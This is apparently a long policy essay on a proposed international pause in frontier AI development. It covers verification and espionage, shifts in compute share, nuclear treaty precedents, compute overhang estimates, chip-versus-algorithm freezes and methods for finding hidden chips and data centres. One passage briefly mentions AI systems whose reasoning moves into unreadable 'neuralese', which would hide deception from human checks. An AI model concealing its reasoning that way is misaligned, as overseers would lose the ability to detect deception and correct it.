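Verification should reassure each government that the other is complying, but it can also make a government fear what inspections will reveal. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspectors need enough access to judge whether a state is complying, and that the same access can show an enemy what to attack. If one government needs to see more than the other can safely reveal, they will fail to agree even though both want to. In one of their cases, Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the government had to weigh the benefit of satisfying United Nations inspectors against the risk that their findings would help its enemies.

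*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this argument to AI. Missile silos are fairly easy to count from outside. Biological weapons are much harder to monitor, because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or pathogens, and an inspector has to go inside to find out which. Data centres fall in between. They are large and visible, but the same chips may serve businesses, scientists, spies and soldiers. An inspector checking the size of a training run might also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. In wartime these facts would help an enemy choose targets.

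Better monitoring technology may not help, because software that can find a forbidden training run in a set of records can also extract other secrets from them. An adversary can store the records until better software exists. In the loop Daley describes, a government that fears spying restricts access, which makes its rival less certain that the government is complying. Opponents of the deal in the rival country then demand stricter checks, which make the fear of spying worse.

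In early 1963, American and Soviet negotiators discussing a ban on all nuclear tests disagreed about how many inspections it needed. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so some on-site inspections were necessary. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to tolerate, and neither came from seismology, as Daley notes. With this and other disputes unresolved, the two governments and Britain banned all tests except underground ones, which were the tests that needed intrusive inspection.

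AI Frontiers argues that openness does less harm in AI than this history suggests. Staff move between laboratories, talk to one another and publish their work, and a determined state could bribe insiders or break into company networks. Inspectors would therefore reveal little that a rival could not steal. This argument is reasonable for trade secrets but weaker for military data centres, which governments guard more closely than companies guard their algorithms. Official access is also more reliable than theft, which may yield only fragments.

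Daley's proposed remedy is equipment that discloses whether a country is complying and as little else as possible, and that lets the inspected country check what it has disclosed. He calls this property "filterability" and says nobody yet knows whether it would withstand a hostile state's efforts to defeat it. Until that is known, a pause that covers only commercial laboratories will be much easier to inspect than one that also covers military sites, but it will leave each government unsure what the other is doing at those sites.

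### Who gains from standing still?

A pause stops the leader and gives everyone behind it time to catch up. Plan A would narrow the gap further because developers would publish their research and countries outside the United States would build up their own stocks of chips, as Tom Davidson explains in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*.

| Share of the world's AI compute | United States | China | Rest of the world |
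|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| In 2040 under Plan A | 35% | 20% | 45% |

Under Plan A, the United States would go from having ten times China's compute to having less than twice as much. It would have far more chips than before, because the world's total would grow enormously, but it would lose its advantage in algorithms. If the deal then failed and a race began, Davidson thinks China would be much better placed to win, partly because of its industrial strength. He considers this objection "far from decisive", because he expects Plan A to reduce the danger of an AI takeover by more than it raises the chance of Chinese domination.

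Plan A calls for other countries to catch up. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) present, Daniel Kokotajlo says it would be terrible for a few chief executives, or one president, to control all the most capable systems. To protect the original leader, he proposes that if the deal collapses, the parties destroy the data centres built since it began, which would roughly restore the balance they started with. Davidson accepts that this would restore the American lead in chips, because each country would keep its original amount of compute in storage. But Chinese engineers would still know the published algorithms and what they had learned about making chips. China would also have an obvious reason to leave the new data centres standing, since destroying them would cut its compute from about half of America's to a tenth.

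Two governments may both want a pause, but at different times. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether a confident China would accept an agreement as invasive as Plan A. In a reply beneath the critique, one of Plan A's authors says that the party falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal, so the United States would become keener if China caught up. This is plausible, but any shift in the race that makes one government more willing is likely to make the other less so.

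Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that there are any terms both governments would accept. The terms that would attract China, shared algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones the United States would find hardest to grant. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to China like containment. Several commentators quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, agree that China might settle for equality but never for permanent inferiority, while the United States would insist on staying ahead. Mowshowitz also thinks mutually acceptable terms will be hard to find, but notes that many past agreements looked similarly impossible until the need for them became great enough.

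American institutions give Beijing reason to expect resistance. The National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish think tank, argues that China benefits on balance from slowing everyone else down while trying to speed up. Anthropic, which called for a global pause mechanism in June, has also published a case for keeping America ahead through tight controls on chip exports. Those two positions are compatible if the lead is meant as leverage in negotiations, but Chinese officials may well read keeping America ahead as the real policy. The dispute over chips has already spoiled one set of safety talks. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the American side brought technical experts to Geneva in 2024 to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought diplomats who wanted the export controls lifted.

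Two governments with equal AI capabilities might still be tempted to race. Goldstein and Salib expect equality to reduce tension, because neither country could dominate the other if both obtained advanced AI at the same time. Their argument applies once both countries have the technology and can deter each other. Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is strongest between near-equals, which applies earlier, when both countries are close to finishing and each has the most to gain from getting there first. A pause near human-level AI would keep them at that earlier stage, possibly for years.

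### Pressure at home

Governments also change their minds for reasons that have little to do with the rival. A ten-year pause would outlast any American president, and a successor might have campaigned against it. As Friedman points out, a president cannot simply order such a pause. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending and legislation, and the Senate must consent to formal treaties. The Chinese leadership can direct its companies more easily, but independent audits and honest disclosure of military work would go against the habits of a one-party state.

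Investors who paid for new chips would lose money every month the chips sat idle, which would give them a reason to lobby against a pause. Plan A avoids much of this conflict by letting AI businesses keep growing, whereas a strict halt would provoke it immediately. Davidson cites Nvidia's successful lobbying against export controls on its products as a small-scale example. The US government tightened those controls again in November, so lobbying does not always succeed, but a pause would threaten far more of companies' income than export controls did.

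Military suppliers have a financial interest in emphasising the race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the heads of Palantir and Scale AI, two technology companies, warned of Chinese or Russian dominance while their firms sought defence work. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale received one for $249 million. Such warnings can be true even if the firms profit from them. But armed forces and intelligence agencies would be among the main judges of whether a rival was complying, and they could always ask for another inspection or an exemption for their own research.

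Public fear would help bring about a pause, but it may fade before the pause ends. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. That figure measures support for a general idea before anyone has given anything up for it. A successful pause would prevent the accidents that keep people worried, while people could still easily imagine the cures and income they had given up. American officials were probably right to relax the recombinant DNA rules after several quiet years, but voters could reach the same conclusion about superintelligence when it was the pause that had prevented accidents.

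Friedman reports that Plan A's authors see a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. That is about 6% a year if the risk is the same every year. The estimate is a judgement, since there is no record of AI pauses to calculate it from, but it comes from people who favour the deal.

### How three nuclear agreements ended

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, without a treaty or inspectors, while they negotiated a permanent ban. At the end of 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had not joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. In the summer of 1961, as the crisis over Berlin worsened, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev decided to resume testing. His government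 announced the decision on 30 August and exploded a bomb two days later. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The Americans, who had prepared less, restarted on 15 September with small underground tests.

An informal AI pause would have much the same weakness as the informal moratorium on nuclear tests, which Soviet scientists could obey while preparing to test again. But the tests themselves were easy to detect, and even a long series of them did not give Moscow lasting superiority. Washington had time to respond, and the American, British and Soviet governments signed the partial test ban less than two years later. If a sudden burst of AI research produced superintelligence, the other government might have no time to respond or negotiate a new agreement.

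Under the Iran nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment and admit international inspectors, and six powers agreed to lift sanctions. The inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the main limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States in May 2018, objecting that the limits were temporary and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran complied for about another year and then exceeded the limits step by step. United Nations sanctions returned in September 2025.

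Verification worked under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, but the agreement collapsed anyway because a new president rejected terms that his predecessor had accepted without Senate ratification. An AI pause adopted by executive decision would be just as vulnerable to a change of president. But Iran restricted its own technology in exchange for money and trade, so the United States could leave without starting a race against an equal. If the United States left an AI pause, China could restart development too, which should make withdrawal less attractive.

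New START, the treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, came into force in 2011. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, while the United States was arming Ukraine, Russia refused to let them restart, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty. Both governments said they would still respect the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026 because its text allowed only one extension and the two governments had not agreed on a replacement.

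Of the three cases, this one is closest in form to an AI pause, with two rivals, equal limits and inspectors on both sides. It shows how a quarrel over something else can end verification long before anyone openly breaks the limits. A crisis over Taiwan could do the same to a pause. Russia and the United States could tolerate losing verification because each had enough warheads to survive some cheating by the other. A few months of unseen AI research might matter much more. The three cases illustrate ways an agreement can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often agreements fail, because all three ended. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, has lasted for more than half a century.

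### What could steady a pause

In the version of the payoff example where racing alone yields 12, cheating is always best in a single round, but repetition can change that. Suppose the governments face the same choice every year, and a violation by either leads both to race from then on. A government that cheats gains 2 in the first year, by getting 12 instead of 10, and loses 6 in every later year, by getting 4 instead of 10. Cheating is then a mistake for any government that gives each year's results more than a quarter of the weight it gives the previous year's, a condition that even a fairly impatient government would meet.

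The calculation assumes that the victim finds out within the year and can still respond. If a single successful violation won the race for good, the violator would face no later losses. An agreement is therefore more stable when it keeps the parties far enough from superintelligence that one violation cannot decide the race. Small steps help for the same reason. A government that cheats on a minor rule gains little and shows that it can't be trusted. If it keeps the rule, its rival has some evidence to rely on when the next step is riskier.

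Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and reversible concessions, along with outside help in settling disputes and domestic laws that could survive a change of leader. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. The United States would therefore give up less by moving first, though this would be less true if Chinese laboratories became more independent.

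Both sides also need to gain something early. Goldstein and Salib observe that nuclear disarmament frees money for schools and hospitals, whereas halting AI means giving up civilian benefits along with military ones. They propose a joint laboratory, better than any other in the world, whose models both countries could use, with the computing power to run them split roughly equally. The laboratory would continue AI development rather than pause it, and it would reassure the two governments only while neither had a better system hidden elsewhere. Under a pause, the governments could adopt a less ambitious version by sharing access to approved medical and scientific systems from the start, so that either would immediately lose something valuable if it left.

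A pause also needs a procedure for settling disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for having the two presidents settle a disagreement over a risky training method by bargaining, threatening and yelling at each other. The author who replied defends this loose arrangement as better than no deal and invites suggestions for a better one. Kokotajlo's model is the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which officials who distrusted each other stayed in constant contact about the details. Such contact would help with honest misunderstandings, but the alliance had a common enemy and broke up soon after that enemy surrendered.

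The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggests agreeing beforehand on events that would make a slowdown legitimate, such as unemployment above 25%. People who expect no such event could accept this agreement as readily as people who expect one soon. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would honour it, since AI developers have already passed many supposed red lines with little hesitation. Governments could make the agreement harder to ignore by writing the triggers into domestic law and rehearsing the response while they still disagree about whether they will ever need it.

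## Does a pause become more dangerous to break the longer it lasts?

A government that breaks a pause in its tenth year may be able to do far more than one that breaks it in the first, because unused capacity, in chips or known algorithms, can build up in the meantime. This unused capacity is called an overhang, and it would allow a sudden jump in AI ability if the pause ended. If the parties halt dangerous research but keep building data centres, the overhang grows every year, even while everyone complies. How fast it grows depends mainly on which activities the agreement still allows.

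### How an overhang builds up

From the first day of a pause, there would be chips that could be moved to AI research. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by the research group Epoch AI, finds that most of the world's AI chips probably serve someone other than the leading developers, and those developers use many of their own chips to answer customers. A government that broke the pause could move all of these chips to research, so the new race could have more computing power than the old one even if no chips had been made in the meantime.

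New chips would add to the existing stock. Under Plan A, companies would keep building data centres to run approved models, and these could also train forbidden ones.

Unused algorithms can pile up too. Plan A requires developers to publish their research, so any methods that the parties ban remain public. Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, points out that a violator could adopt all of them almost at once. A pause that also banned the research would leave fewer methods to adopt, though researchers would still remember ideas they had not yet tried.

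Over time, more countries and companies would also become able to break the pause. Astral Codex Ten warns that training which now takes a data centre the size of a city may eventually need only the hardware of a university department. Anyone might then be hiding a powerful enough computer, and governments might need authoritarian-looking measures to prevent it.

### Davidson's calculation

Plan A would nearly stop algorithmic progress from about 2030, just short of an intelligence explosion, while the world's compute kept growing. It assumes that the stock of compute grows by a factor of 10^0.7, or about five, each year from 2030 to 2033, which multiplies it roughly 100-fold. It then assumes one more year of growth at that rate, followed by slower growth by a factor of 10^0.1 to 10^0.3 a year. Davidson uses the middle of that range and gets another 100-fold increase by 2040, for a total increase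 of about 10,000-fold.

The authors also estimate that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase would therefore make it about 25 times as fast (5 × 5), and a ten-thousandfold increase about 625 times as fast (5⁴). At those speeds, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

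The year-long explosion is Davidson's example, and the growth rates and fivefold speed-up are the Plan A team's estimates, so none of the inputs was measured. The speed-up matters most because the calculation applies it four times.

| Speed-up from ten times the compute | Length of the explosion in 2033 | Length of the explosion in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3 months | 23 days |
| Threefold | 6 weeks | 4 to 5 days |
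| Fivefold | 2 weeks | 14 hours |

With a twofold speed-up, a government that learned of a violation within a week would still have time to act in either year. With a fivefold speed-up, it would have about a week in 2033 and no time in 2040.

Plan A also assumes that the stock of chips grows faster than it does today. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts current growth at about 2.2-fold a year, down from 3.4-fold in the past, and projects a fall to 1.25-fold by 2031 because of bottlenecks in chipmaking. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, earlier work by the Plan A team, projected 2.25-fold a year up to the end of 2027. If the stock grew 2.2-fold a year from 2030, it would be only about ten times larger by 2033, and the year-long explosion would take ten weeks. Plan A's faster rate is for a scenario in which AI has transformed the economy, with annual growth of about 85% by 2032–33, as Rodriguez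 and Cox report. The parties could also agree to a lower rate, so the size of the overhang depends partly on policy.

More chips can't shorten every step of research. A commenter on Davidson's essay on the discussion forum LessWrong objected that nobody can have the result of a week-long experiment until the week is over. Suppose that 30 days of the original year consist of such waiting. The explosion would then take about six weeks in 2033 and a little over 30 days in 2040, and no number of chips could bring it below 30 days. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, which Davidson co-wrote, had already given time lags as a reason not to expect an extremely sudden explosion. The figure of 14 hours should therefore be read as a lower limit. A drop from a year to a month or two is easier to believe, and would still be a serious problem for a government that needs weeks to confirm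 a violation and agree on a response.

### Why a government might move first

If one government discovered its rival's year-long explosion after a month, it would have eleven months left to respond. If the explosion took two weeks, the discovery would come about two weeks too late. Each government would then have to consider starting its own explosion first, even if it preferred the pause to continue. Each would also know that its rival was making the same calculation, and a false alarm might lead one of the governments to start.

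The spread of chips makes this worse. By 2040, on Davidson's figures, a country with 1% of the world's compute would have 100 times as much as the whole world had in 2030. Suppose that each project able to start an explosion has a 1% chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so within ten years is about 18% with two such projects and about 87% with 20.

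However, a faster intelligence explosion also gives the violator less time to check whether each new system is safe, so a government that takes misalignment seriously would have more reason to hold back. The temptation to break the pause is greatest for a government that fears its rival and trusts its own engineers.

People who already expect disaster have less reason to worry about an overhang. Davidson observes that if an ordinary intelligence explosion is 99% likely to cause human extinction, a hundredfold acceleration cannot raise the risk much. Someone who expects a chip shortage to prevent an explosion and puts the risk of extinction at 10% has much more to lose from a deal that removes the shortage and then collapses.

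Suppose, as an invented example, that a deal has an even chance of lasting and that the risk of extinction is 5% if it does. The pessimist thinks a failed deal would raise the risk from 99% without a deal to 99.9%. For him the deal almost halves the overall risk, to about 52%. The optimist thinks a failed deal would raise the risk from 10% to 40%, so for him the deal more than doubles the overall risk, to 22.5%. He should sign only if he expects the risk after a collapse to be below 15%. Two governments could therefore accept all of Davidson's arithmetic and disagree about Plan A solely because they estimate these risks differently.

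### Limiting chips or limiting algorithms

The size of the overhang depends on which inputs the parties freeze. There are four main designs.

| Design | What secret projects could gain | What would be ready for a sudden restart | How easily governments could change course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips grow, algorithms freeze | Few new methods if the freeze works, but most of any that developers publish | A huge stock of chips and any banned methods | With difficulty, since they would have to destroy valuable data centres and factories |
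| Chips freeze, algorithms advance slowly | A steady supply of better methods | The original chips, running better methods | Fairly easily, by building more chips, though this takes time |
| Both freeze | Little beyond what they had at the start | The original chips and methods | Easily, by relaxing either limit |
| Governments dismantle part of the chip supply chain | No new methods if research also stops, but any hidden chips become more valuable | Few chips, and no quick way to make more | With great difficulty, since they would have to rebuild the industry |

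### Letting chips grow

The Plan A team prefers chip growth partly because chips are easier to control, since a secret project can copy a published method but not a data centre. The team's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects if developers published nearly everything. The estimate falls to 47% with redacted reports, and to 14% if researchers lived inside sealed data centres and could not communicate with anyone outside. The team calls these numbers very rough and says its members are not security experts. It concludes that the best protection against leaks is to have few new methods to leak, and it expects compulsory publication to help by removing the commercial reward for finding them.

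The other reason is safety. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, which people can check for signs of deception. A more efficient design might reason in internal strings of numbers that nobody can read, which researchers call "neuralese". Developers with plenty of chips could build more capable models by making the readable kind larger, but with few chips they would be under more pressure to adopt neuralese. Davidson agrees that this is a large advantage for Plan A, though he adds that researchers will have to learn to align neuralese systems eventually.

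However, it may be hard to stop algorithms from improving while the number of chips grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* draws on a 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which found that some methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about a sixth of its predecessor's compute in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP, but only about a ninetieth at the scale at which researchers introduced it in 2017. Plan A would enlarge the biggest training runs from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035. As runs grew, even a clumsy first attempt at such a method would show an obvious benefit, so researchers would find it hard to overlook. The two kinds of overhang would also multiply each other, because a banned method that saves little today might save a lot on the chips of 2035.

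Davidson raised the overhang problem in comments on a draft of Plan A, and *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* lists his essay among the constructive criticisms of the plan. The Plan A team expects a smooth intelligence explosion lasting months or years, though it reports heated disagreement among its members. Its main answer to the overhang is Kokotajlo's proposal to destroy the newer data centres if the deal collapses. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox present, Kokotajlo accepts that without this step, a race after a failed deal might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute and would go faster. The hundredfold figure matches Davidson's for 2033, but Davidson's figure for 2040 is a hundred times larger.

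One author has written that the team's preference for chip growth assumes a deal backed by this threat of destruction. If governments would not carry out the threat, most of the case for allowing chip growth would fail. The team has since suggested studying a version of Plan A that limits chips instead, and concedes that this version would be easier to enforce.

### Freezing chips

Davidson leans towards that version, in which the parties would stop building chips and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. He is unsure which approach is safer, but thinks this one would be easier to reverse. Governments that began with a limit on chips could build more data centres if they found that they could not trust the new algorithms. Starting with chip growth would be harder to undo, because governments that then found they could not detect violations quickly would have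 to demolish some of the most valuable property in the world.

A limit on chips would probably slow algorithmic progress as well. Researchers test new methods by running experiments, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that slower growth in compute will make those experiments harder to run. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model algorithmic progress as the result of investment in compute. They find that the length of the tasks AI can complete grows in proportion to compute, so a slowdown in chips slows both algorithmic progress and the growth in task length. But they assume that software alone can't drive an intelligence explosion, so their model can't show that a chip limit would prevent one.

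The history of language models gives this view some support. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that the compute needed for a given result fell 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have fallen only 155-fold, or a little less than twofold a year. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues assumes a threefold fall each year. At the slower rate, runs small enough to go unreported under the treaty would take about seven years to match runs large enough to be forbidden, instead of just over four.

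This evidence covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Much of the recent progress came from later stages, which nobody has measured as carefully. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cautions that different assumptions can change some estimates of algorithmic progress by almost a factor of ten, and that better data may account for much of that progress.

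The main drawback of this design is that secret projects would benefit from the legal research. Davidson suggests tightening security, favouring methods that work only on very large clusters, and writing software that runs badly on unapproved hardware. These measures would not help against a discovery that let a small cluster do the work of a large one. In a discussion of Zvi Mowshowitz's overview of Plan A, one defender of the plan's modelling replied to this fear that such leaps have been rare. That is some comfort, but a 20-year pause would give researchers a long time to find one.

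A chip limit still looks like the better starting point, because mistakes with it are easier to correct. One contributor to Plan A who prefers a chip limit guesses that tight limits could gain 15 to 30 years.

### Freezing both

The draft treaty, with its cap on training runs and its research ban, comes closest to this design. Of the designs that preserve the chip industry, this one gives secret projects the least help. It also reduces the problem of espionage because, as the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* notes, the parties could enforce it largely by declaring their chips and inspecting buildings, without seeing each other's algorithms.

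Forethought concludes that if progress at a fixed scale is as slow as the pretraining evidence suggests, a cap on training runs would last longer by itself and the parties would have less need for a research ban. This matters because the ban restricts ordinary scientists more than any other part of the treaty does. But the parties would be relying on an uncertain estimate, and they might discover that it was wrong only after someone had found a better method.

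An overhang can still build up during a freeze on AI research if factories keep adding to the stock of chips. In Plan S, the AI Futures Project's version of a complete halt, chip factories could keep expanding slowly under regulation. One reader called this a mistake because AI progress after the pause might then be much faster than it would have been without one. If factories made only enough chips to replace worn-out ones, a restart after ten years would begin from roughly the same position as a restart after one.

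### Dismantling the chip industry

Another reader of Plan A proposed destroying a large share of existing AI chips, along with the most advanced chip factories. Governments would also destroy the lithography machines that print the finest circuits and the equipment for making those machines, and disperse the engineers so that their shared knowledge faded. The industry is a practical target because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. If the deal later failed, no country could resume the race at full speed until it had rebuilt much of the industry.

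A member of the Plan A team replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about hidden chips. A secret project with 100,000 chips would matter little in a world full of legal data centres, but it might own the largest cluster anywhere if the world had dismantled its chip industry. If talks about how to restart safely dragged on until 2040, the project might have improved its algorithms tenfold or a hundredfold by then. The reader answered that chips in heavy use last only about five years, and that the project would lack the robots and factories to turn a cleverer AI into military power.

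Dismantling the factories would also be dangerous. The last country with a working factory would have an enormous advantage, so both powers would have to destroy their plants in small, matched steps, and each would have a reason to delay. If they later decided they needed more capable AI for safety research, they would have to wait for the industry to recover. Governments would therefore need to be confident from the start that they wanted a pause lasting decades.

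## Could states find hidden chips and data centres?

Unless governments dismantle the chip industry, a pause leaves millions of working AI chips, and each side needs to know where the other's are. The search has five steps. Investigators count the chips made and sold, trace them to buildings, look for undeclared buildings, inspect the known sites, and check what the declared chips are doing.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whose cooperation they need. A state can use national technical means on its own. Access-dependent methods, such as inspections, need the permission of the state under suspicion. Hardware-dependent methods need chipmakers to add something to their products, so the agreement has to cover chipmakers as well.

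| Step | What a state can do alone | What needs the other state's permission | What needs new hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | Study customs data, payments and its own companies' sales | Put inspectors in the other state's chip factories | Nothing |
| Trace them to sites | Follow shipments and company ownership | See the other state's customer records | Chips that report their location |
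| Look for undeclared sites | Use satellites, heat images and estimates of power use | Visit a suspicious building | Nothing |
| Inspect declared sites | Nothing | Count chips and install cameras | Nothing |
| Check what declared chips do | Spy, or hear from insiders | Read logs and rerun samples of the work | Monitoring devices, or chips that record their own activity |

A government can begin the first three steps before any agreement exists, and American agencies already do some of this work to enforce export controls. The last two steps require the other government to admit outsiders.

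### Counting chips

Investigators concentrate on chips because frontier AI requires them, which is the first reason given in the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). It also helps that very few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced logic chips (the main processors). Probably only two or three plants can produce the generation that most AI chips use. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor.

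These chokepoints let investigators count the same chips in several ways. Nvidia's sales should match TSMC's output, and both should match purchases of memory, since each type of processor needs a known number of memory stacks. If a company bought enough memory for 100,000 more chips than it reported making, inspectors could ask it to explain the difference.

Inspectors can't tell from records alone exactly how many working chips a factory makes, because some processors are defective and the share varies. If a plant prints 600,000 AI processors a month and inspectors know the failure rate only to within two percentage points, up to 12,000 working chips could go missing every month without contradicting the records. Under the draft treaty, inspectors might therefore install cameras in factories, count components at different stages of production and confirm that staff dispose of defective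 parts.

Chips sold before the pause are harder to account for, because no inspectors were watching when factories made them and sales records don't cover later resale or breakage. The same percentage error also leaves more chips unaccounted for as the stock grows. Plan A assumes that the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so a 1% error would cover two million of them. Inspectors would also have to watch companies destroy worn-out chips, since broken and missing chips otherwise look the same in the accounts.

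### China's own production

American officials can examine Nvidia's books and ask Taiwan about TSMC's. They have no comparable access to Huawei, which designs AI chips in China, or SMIC, which manufactures them. Chips made and used in China don't appear in customs data either. As China makes more of its own chips, foreign records will cover a smaller share of the country's stock.

Outsiders can still estimate Chinese output from imports of machines and memory, but they have to guess how close to capacity the factories run and how many of their chips fail. The import records are also incomplete. A US congressional committee found that Chinese firms use shell companies to get past customer checks at foreign chip factories, and that weak after-sale controls let Chinese plants keep restricted tools running.

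Under Plan A, both governments would order chip companies and factories to sell only to licensed customers, and each would send auditors to check that the other's companies obeyed. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, calls this part easy because all the relevant companies and factories are in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of them. The orders may well be easy to give, but American auditors inside SMIC would also learn how far Chinese chipmaking has advanced, which the officials who run American export controls would like to know. Beijing would give up significant secrecy, and Washington would still depend mainly on Beijing for information about chips that Chinese factories made before the auditors arrived.

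### From sales records to buildings

Chip accounting has already exposed one large gap without any treaty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000 or so are unexplained. They may have gone to China, but the discrepancy alone doesn't prove it.

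In *Covert Compute*, written for the Washington research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace other routes. Some restricted chips appear to reach China through university purchases, and others through shipments via Southeast Asia. Kondi did this without Beijing's permission, so an intelligence agency with more money and secret sources could presumably do much better. But this kind of tracing is best at showing that a route exists. It seldom shows which building a chip ended up in, and it can't rule out other routes.

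Inspections help detect smuggling only if the inspectors check for it. A broker told reporters that a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger a compulsory inspection by Nvidia staff, who wanted to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI counts the chips in that order as allegedly smuggled.

Chips could also report their own location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a system in which a chip answers signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from that server. Combining answers to several servers can narrow the area. The chip signs each answer with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. The system would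 therefore need new chips, or a second processor beside each existing one, with stronger protection against tampering than chips have now. It could confirm roughly where a chip is without letting a foreigner into the building, which makes it attractive to governments.

### Looking for undeclared buildings

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling roughly double that. A hundred thousand of them need about 140 megawatts, which is more than the average demand of 100,000 American homes. Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, which is why Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising. Ordinary satellite images can show details less than a metre across, enough to reveal cooling units and deliveries of equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, routinely uses satellite images to check what governments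 tell it and to plan its visits. Outside analysts have used commercial images to spot new tunnelling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site.

If a state could measure the electricity reaching a building, with its own instruments or stolen grid data, it could estimate how many operations the chips inside were performing. Wasil and colleagues caution that such estimates are crude and may reveal only large violations. Estimating will also get harder, because chips are becoming more efficient and the same amount of compute needs less power every year.

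Satellites can show that a building is warm and has a large power supply, but this is true of many legal buildings. Suppose a country has 1,000 buildings large and hot enough to be data centres, five of them are secret data centres, and analysts classify 95% of the buildings correctly. The analysts would probably flag all five, along with about 50 innocent buildings. Their government would then want about 55 visits, perhaps including some to military bases. That is far more than the three or seven a year that test-ban negotiators argued over in 1963.

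Combining more than one kind of evidence would reduce the false alarms if the methods fail for different reasons. Heat and power use are nearly the same signal, so a building that goes undetected by one will often go undetected by the other. Customs data and reports from insiders would add more, because they don't depend on what the building looks like from outside.

### Why many researchers would rather track chips

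In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and data centres, but they expect tracking chips to be more reliable. They argue that a secret data centre may be hard to detect, while the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch. Their other main reason is that distributed training lets chips at several sites work together on one model.

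Developers normally put the chips for a training run in one place because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data constantly. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and send each other compressed updates, so a state could use many modest sites instead of one large one. Scher and Thiergart give a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that might contribute to a forbidden run. On the figures above, 5,000 H100s need about 7 megawatts, so such a site would hardly stand out among ordinary factories.

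Distributed training weakens the search for buildings much more than it weakens chip accounting, because dividing the chips among more buildings does not change how many are missing from the accounts. If a country has bought a million chips and declares 900,000, inspectors know they are looking for 100,000, whether those are in one building or twenty. But the accounts cover only chips that somebody recorded. Governments still need satellites and spies to find chips from a secret factory, or from one whose books outsiders have never seen.

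It is uncertain how well distributed training would work at the scale of a frontier model. Covenant-72B, one of the larger models trained this way, used about 20 groups of chips, while a frontier run of the same kind would need thousands. Nobody has published a comparison with the same model trained in the usual way, so it is unclear how much efficiency is lost. Coordinating many sites would also require more staff and suppliers, any of whom might reveal the project.

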